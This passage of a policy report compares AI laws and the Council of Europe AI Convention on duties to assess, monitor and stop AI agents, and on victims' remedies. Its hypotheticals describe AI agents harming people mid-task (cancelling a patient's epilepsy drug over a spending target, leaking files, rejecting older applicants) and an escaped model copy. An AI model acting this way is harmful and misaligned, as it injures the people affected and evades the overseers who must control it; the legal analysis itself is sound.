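The EU also has a human rights due diligence law that covers all industries, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. It makes part of what the Guiding Principles expect of companies a legal duty. Amendments that entered into force on 18 March 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies it covers.

The directive originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. For companies from outside the EU, the only threshold is a turnover of €1.5 billion in the EU. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* reports that the directive also covers parent companies of groups above these thresholds and some large franchising and licensing businesses.

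Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta easily exceed the turnover threshold. A European developer with 1,000 employees falls below the employee threshold, however powerful its models are. The software firm Compliance Solutions says the duties apply from 26 July 2029 and the maximum penalty is 3% of global turnover.

The directive does not generally require a developer to address harm from customers' use of its products. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers. On the customer side, it covers only certain partners that distribute, transport or store products for the company. If the pharmacy agent cancels an epilepsy drug, the directive would not require the model's developer to press the pharmacy chain to fix the problem, although the developer should do so under Principle 13 of the Guiding Principles.

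If the chain is large enough, the directive may require it to assess the danger to patients and prevent it, because running the agent is part of the chain's own operations. The chain may also have to examine the software firm as a supplier. The directive could therefore regulate a large company that uses an AI agent more than it regulates the company that developed the model.

### What have Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland done?

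Norway has declared the first option but has not yet put an AI law into force. In June 2025, the government published a draft law that would incorporate the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law, and it aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. For now, a Norwegian company that runs an AI agent must follow general laws, including the EU's data protection rules, which require it to assess uses of personal data that are likely to pose a high risk. Norway's answer to the three questions should be close to the EU's, with the same gaps.

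Ukraine has chosen the second option and begun with voluntary measures. Its digital ministry set out a two-stage plan in a 2024 white paper. Companies first receive guidance, tools for assessing their systems and a chance to test products with regulators. A law modelled on the AI Act follows later. Several Ukrainian technology companies signed a voluntary code of conduct in late 2024. None of these voluntary measures requires a company to assess, monitor or stop an AI agent. The plan is reasonable for a country at war with limited money for new regulators, but it would not fully address the risks without the second stage.

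Switzerland has not declared an option. In February 2025, its government decided to ratify the Convention without copying the AI Act, and to change laws for particular sectors where possible. It is still preparing the draft legislation. Swiss data protection law already requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data and, in most cases, to tell people about important, fully automated decisions. As in Norway, these duties could exclude an agent that handles no personal data.

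### What about the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada?

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators, which apply general principles for AI within their own fields. In 2024, the government promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models but has not yet enacted them. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models with the companies' agreement.

Britain has no AI statute, but its older laws may impose stronger duties than that suggests. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must, so far as is reasonably practicable, avoid exposing the public to health or safety risks from their business. Related regulations require employers to assess those risks. A British pharmacy chain whose AI agent could leave patients without medicine would therefore have to assess and control that danger, even if no one intended it. But these laws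 would do little about an agent that only leaked patients' files, and the regulator may lack the expertise to examine a general-purpose model.

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give advice. The law contains no penalties and does not specifically require companies to assess autonomous systems or be able to switch them off.

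Canada's 2022 bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have made companies assess high-impact systems, reduce their risks and monitor whether the safeguards worked. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI but no general statute that imposes these duties.

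### Does US law require companies to control their systems?

Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The US government has used other powers to restrict models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. The government has shown that it can stop a company from supplying a model, but these actions create no standing duty for companies to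 assess or monitor their systems, and the public has little way of knowing which standards officials apply.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
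- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with harm that no person intended. If it became law, a developer could not avoid liability simply by arguing that nobody had told the model to break into a network. An earlier bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list the bill among recent measures that address loss of control, along with the EU's code of practice and a California law,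 Senate Bill 53.

The California law has applied since January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, including a model that escapes its developer's control. As Pistillo points out, the law also expressly covers risks from developers' internal use of their models, which the AI Act does not mention. But it applies only to very large harms and does not specifically require companies to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

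### Does the first option protect people more?

The table compares duties under laws written specifically for AI.

| Signatory | Declared option | Assess? | Monitor? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | First | Yes for the most capable models; high-risk systems from December 2027 | Same as for assessment | Developers must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order a recall; stop function for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
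| Norway | First | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Ukraine | Second | No | No | No |
| Switzerland | None yet | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | None yet | No | No | No |
| Japan | None yet | No | No | No |
| Canada | None yet | No | No | No |
| United States | None yet | Only under state law, such as California's for catastrophic risks | Mainly incident reports under state law | No general duty |

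People in the EU have more protection than people in the other places listed, but not because the EU chose the first option. The EU adopted the AI Act two years before declaring that choice. Norway made the same choice on the day the Convention opened for signature but still has no AI law in force. When it passes one, it will do so mainly because of its close economic ties with the EU. Such ties also influence Ukraine, which chose the second option but wants to join the EU and expects to adopt similar rules.

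With only three declarations, any comparison between the two options is weak. National laws also vary in ways the options do not explain. For example, California law gives a developer in San Francisco a clearer duty on internal deployment than the AI Act does, even though the United States has neither declared an option nor ratified the Convention.

The first option could matter more later by making it harder for a party to weaken its laws. If the EU repealed its rules on risk assessment, other parties could ask how it still complied with Article 16. This pressure seems modest so far, since the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems less than two months after making its declaration on 15 May 2026.

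## Who can enforce the duty, and what can a victim obtain?

No court hears complaints under the Convention. Other governments can question what a party has done about AI companies, but they cannot force it to do more. A victim seeking compensation must rely mainly on national law, and can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights only against a state. Claims over highly autonomous systems are especially difficult because the company usually holds the evidence, and even the company may not know why the system did something harmful.

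### How do the parties supervise one another?

Under Article 24 of the Council of Europe Convention, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report must cover private actors as well as public authorities, whichever option the party has chosen. If the Convention took effect on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029.

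The Conference consists of representatives of the parties, so governments review one another. Under Article 23, it can discuss problems with the Convention, including the effects of a party's declaration, and recommend how to interpret or apply the text. It could, for example, recommend that parties choosing the second option still give people a way to complain about companies, but the recommendation would not be binding. Stoyanova notes that Article 23 does not describe the Conference as an oversight body, although she thinks making recommendations arguably involves some oversight.

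The Convention sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The Conference has twelve months from the Convention's entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure, which will govern how it decides the format of the reports. It must adopt the rules by consensus, which the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines as the absence of sustained objection, so a single government could delay their adoption.

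If two parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They could agree to arbitration, but neither could force the other into it. Individuals and companies cannot use this procedure. Victims' groups may have more success with the public hearings that the Conference can hold "where appropriate".

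### What oversight must exist inside each country?

Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention, and to give it the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Because this article is in Chapter VII, it still binds a party that chooses to take other measures on private companies instead of applying Chapters II to VI to them. Ukraine would still need a body to check how it addresses the risks from private companies.

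A party can give this task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority or a national human rights institution. The drafters also accepted oversight units inside government bodies, provided they have enough distance from the officials and politicians concerned. As Stoyanova notes, the drafters did not mention distance from companies, which may influence the technical standards that regulators rely on.

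Article 26 does not require the oversight body to have the power to inspect a company, fine it or order it to switch off an agent. According to Stoyanova, the first draft provided for national supervisory authorities and a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system, but the negotiators removed both. She contrasts the Convention with the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, under which authorities can issue decisions, impose penalties and take part in legal proceedings. The Explanatory Report suggests that the oversight body may also receive victims' complaints, but the Convention does not require this.

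### What do Articles 14 and 15 offer a victim?

Suppose an AI agent interviews a 58-year-old woman in Oslo for a job at a private company and rejects her without anyone reviewing the decision. She suspects that the agent favours younger applicants. Norway has declared the first option, so if it were a party and the Convention were in force, Article 14 would require it to have measures ensuring that:

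- someone documents the relevant information about the agent and its use, and gives it to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to her
- this information is sufficient for her to contest the decision and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the agent itself
- she has an effective way to complain to a competent authority

Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. One example in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report is human review before or after the decision. The applicant should also normally be told that she is talking to an AI system, but Norway would only have to "seek to ensure" this, as appropriate for the context.

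Two thresholds limit these protections. The duty to document information covers only systems that could "significantly" affect human rights, and the safeguards in Article 15 apply only when a system has a significant impact. The information must be sufficient to contest a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" that decision. Each party decides what these terms mean, in line with its human rights obligations. A rejection by an agent acting alone should meet both thresholds. If a recruiter glanced at the agent's score before making the final choice, the company could argue that the score did not substantially inform that choice.

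Stoyanova objects that the word "significantly" creates two tiers of harm, whereas human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences too. The general duty to make remedies available, in Article 14(1), has no such threshold, which partly answers her objection. But it covers only "violations of human rights", and only to the extent that a party's international obligations already require remedies, so it may add little.

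Articles 14 and 15 apply in full to private companies only if the state has chosen the first option. In Ukraine, the same applicant could benefit from them if a public employer rejected her, but if a private employer did, she would depend on whatever remedies Ukrainian law already provided.

The EU, which chose the first option, has begun to set up complaint procedures. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must identify themselves so that officials can assess their standing, and that only the whistleblower tool allows anonymity. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but it does not compensate the victim. In its 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights questioned how effective complaints to the AI Office would be, partly because the AI Act did not let public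 interest organisations bring them.

### Can a victim go to the European Court of Human Rights?

A person, group or non-governmental organisation can apply to the Strasbourg court if they claim to be the victim of a violation by a state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The applicant must first use the remedies available in national courts, then apply within four months of the final decision.

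Someone harmed by a company's AI agent would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them. If they won, the court could order the state to pay compensation, and the state would have to correct the failure.

People who fear a future harm also have difficulty getting their complaints heard. In the *KlimaSeniorinnen* case, the court heard the association's complaint but rejected those of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough. The court might not hear a complaint from a group worried about humans losing control of AI, even though it heard the association's.

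The AI Convention could indirectly help a victim who brings a case to the European Court of Human Rights. As Stoyanova explains, the court regularly uses other treaties, including those of the Council of Europe, to interpret the ECHR. When it considers whether a state took reasonable steps against an AI risk, it could look to Article 16 of the AI Convention for examples of such steps, without creating a new obligation. The court may be able to do this even if the state is not a party to the AI Convention. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a trade union case, it took account of treaty provisions that Turkey had not accepted.

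Victims cannot use this route against the EU, which has not joined the ECHR, or against the United States, Canada or Japan. A victim in Canada could complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings are not binding. The United States and Japan have not accepted that procedure.

### What can a victim obtain without going to court?

The third pillar of the Guiding Principles, on access to remedy, consists of Principles 25 to 31:

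- Principle 25: States must take appropriate steps to ensure that people harmed by companies within their territory or jurisdiction have access to an effective remedy. This might be an apology, compensation, a penalty for the company or an order to stop.
- Principles 26 and 27: States should reduce barriers to the courts, such as high costs, and offer other complaint procedures alongside them.
- Principles 28 to 30: States should make it easier to use complaint procedures that they do not run themselves. Companies should set up or join procedures for people they may harm, and industry initiatives should make sure that such procedures are available.
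- Principle 31: Complaint procedures outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. Companies should also consult the people for whom their own procedures are intended.

A company's own complaints procedure may be the quickest way to correct a simple mistake. The Working Group's report to the UN Human Rights Council cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff and other stakeholders can raise concerns about its use of AI. But a company has an interest in the outcome of a complaint against itself, and the Working Group suggests that independent bodies could handle some complaints. It also identifies a more basic problem, that people may not know a company used AI.

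Victims can also turn to a national contact point, an office that governments must set up when they adopt the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026), anyone with an interest, from any country, can submit a case about a company operating in or from the contact point's country. In principle, a Norwegian patient could therefore complain to the US contact point about a Californian developer.

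The contact point can offer mediation and publish recommendations, but it cannot order a company to pay. In 2025, contact points brought more companies to mediation than in previous years, but a smaller share of cases ended in agreement. Some offices still did not have enough resources.

A case about spyware illustrates these limits. In 2013, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point could not verify the supply, but it concluded that the company had not met the OECD's standards on human rights policy and due diligence. It recommended changes, but the activists received no compensation.

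Contact points now have more specific guidance for cases about AI. At a summit in India in 2026, the OECD released due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from Australia's contact point (AusNCP). In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting affected people, but criticises the OECD for not spelling out the gaps in other AI standards and laws, particularly on remedy.

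### How does autonomy weaken a claim?

In the pharmacy example, suppose a patient has a seizure after the ordering agent cancels her epilepsy drug. Unless the pharmacy chain logged the agent's actions, it may be impossible for her or anyone else to show why the order disappeared. The feasibility study that preceded the Convention called for logs, which, as Stoyanova explains, can help to establish whether an AI system caused a harm. Article 16(2)(f) of the Convention requires documentation of risks and impacts, but this need not include a record of each action.

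Even with complete logs, the patient may be unable to prove causation. The logs might show that the agent cancelled the order after reading a spending target, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the software firm's instructions or the chain's settings. Running the agent again might not settle this, because it could produce a different result. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have received the drug and that it would have prevented the seizure.

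Article 14(2)(b) would be little help to the pharmacy patient, because it is mainly about contesting decisions, and the agent made a decision about stock, not about her. The patients in the hospital case have the same problem, because a leak harmed them rather than a decision. They could try to contest the use of the system itself, but the Convention provides for this only "where relevant and appropriate". The rule on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system would not help the pharmacy patient either, because she never interacted with the agent.

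Finally, a valid claim is worth little if the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody can find out who runs the agent.

### Which of the proposed solutions are already law?

The main proposals are to shift the burden of proof, impose strict liability (liability without fault), require insurance, and make companies keep records. Each is already law somewhere, but mostly for particular products or kinds of harm.

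The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems from December 2027, but probably not for the pharmacy agent. UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU and Japan apply, already requires cars with automated lane-keeping to record when the system takes over and when it hands back control.

The Working Group's report to the UN Human Rights Council recommends shifting the burden of proof for AI-related harm to companies and public authorities. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a weaker rule, under which courts would sometimes presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

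The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 helps some victims claim compensation from manufacturers. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

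These rules would help the pharmacy patient in a claim against the software firm, and perhaps against the model's developer. However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has, so a firm that never kept logs might avoid the first presumption. In most cases, a manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be a strong defence for the maker of a new kind of agent.

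California has dealt with autonomy more directly. Since January 2026, its law AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Compulsory insurance exists for some autonomous machines but not for AI agents in general. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, for example, requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay the victim of an accident first. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the EU has not adopted either.

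What a victim in the EU can obtain therefore depends heavily on the type of harm:

| Victim | Most promising claim | Help with proof |
|---|---|---|
| An older applicant whom an agent rejected | Discrimination, against the employer | Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it |
| A patient who had a seizure | Product liability, against the software firm | The court may have to presume a defect or causal link |
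| A patient whose files an agent published | Data protection, against the hospital | The hospital must prove that it was not responsible |
| A person harmed by an escaped copy with no known operator | No reliable claim | None |

Data protection law covers distress as well as financial loss, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that fear of misuse can count as damage.

A person harmed by an escaped copy may have nobody to sue. Road traffic law offers a possible model, because every EU country has a fund for people injured by unidentified or uninsured drivers. The Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, countries to create compensation schemes for cases in which no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent.
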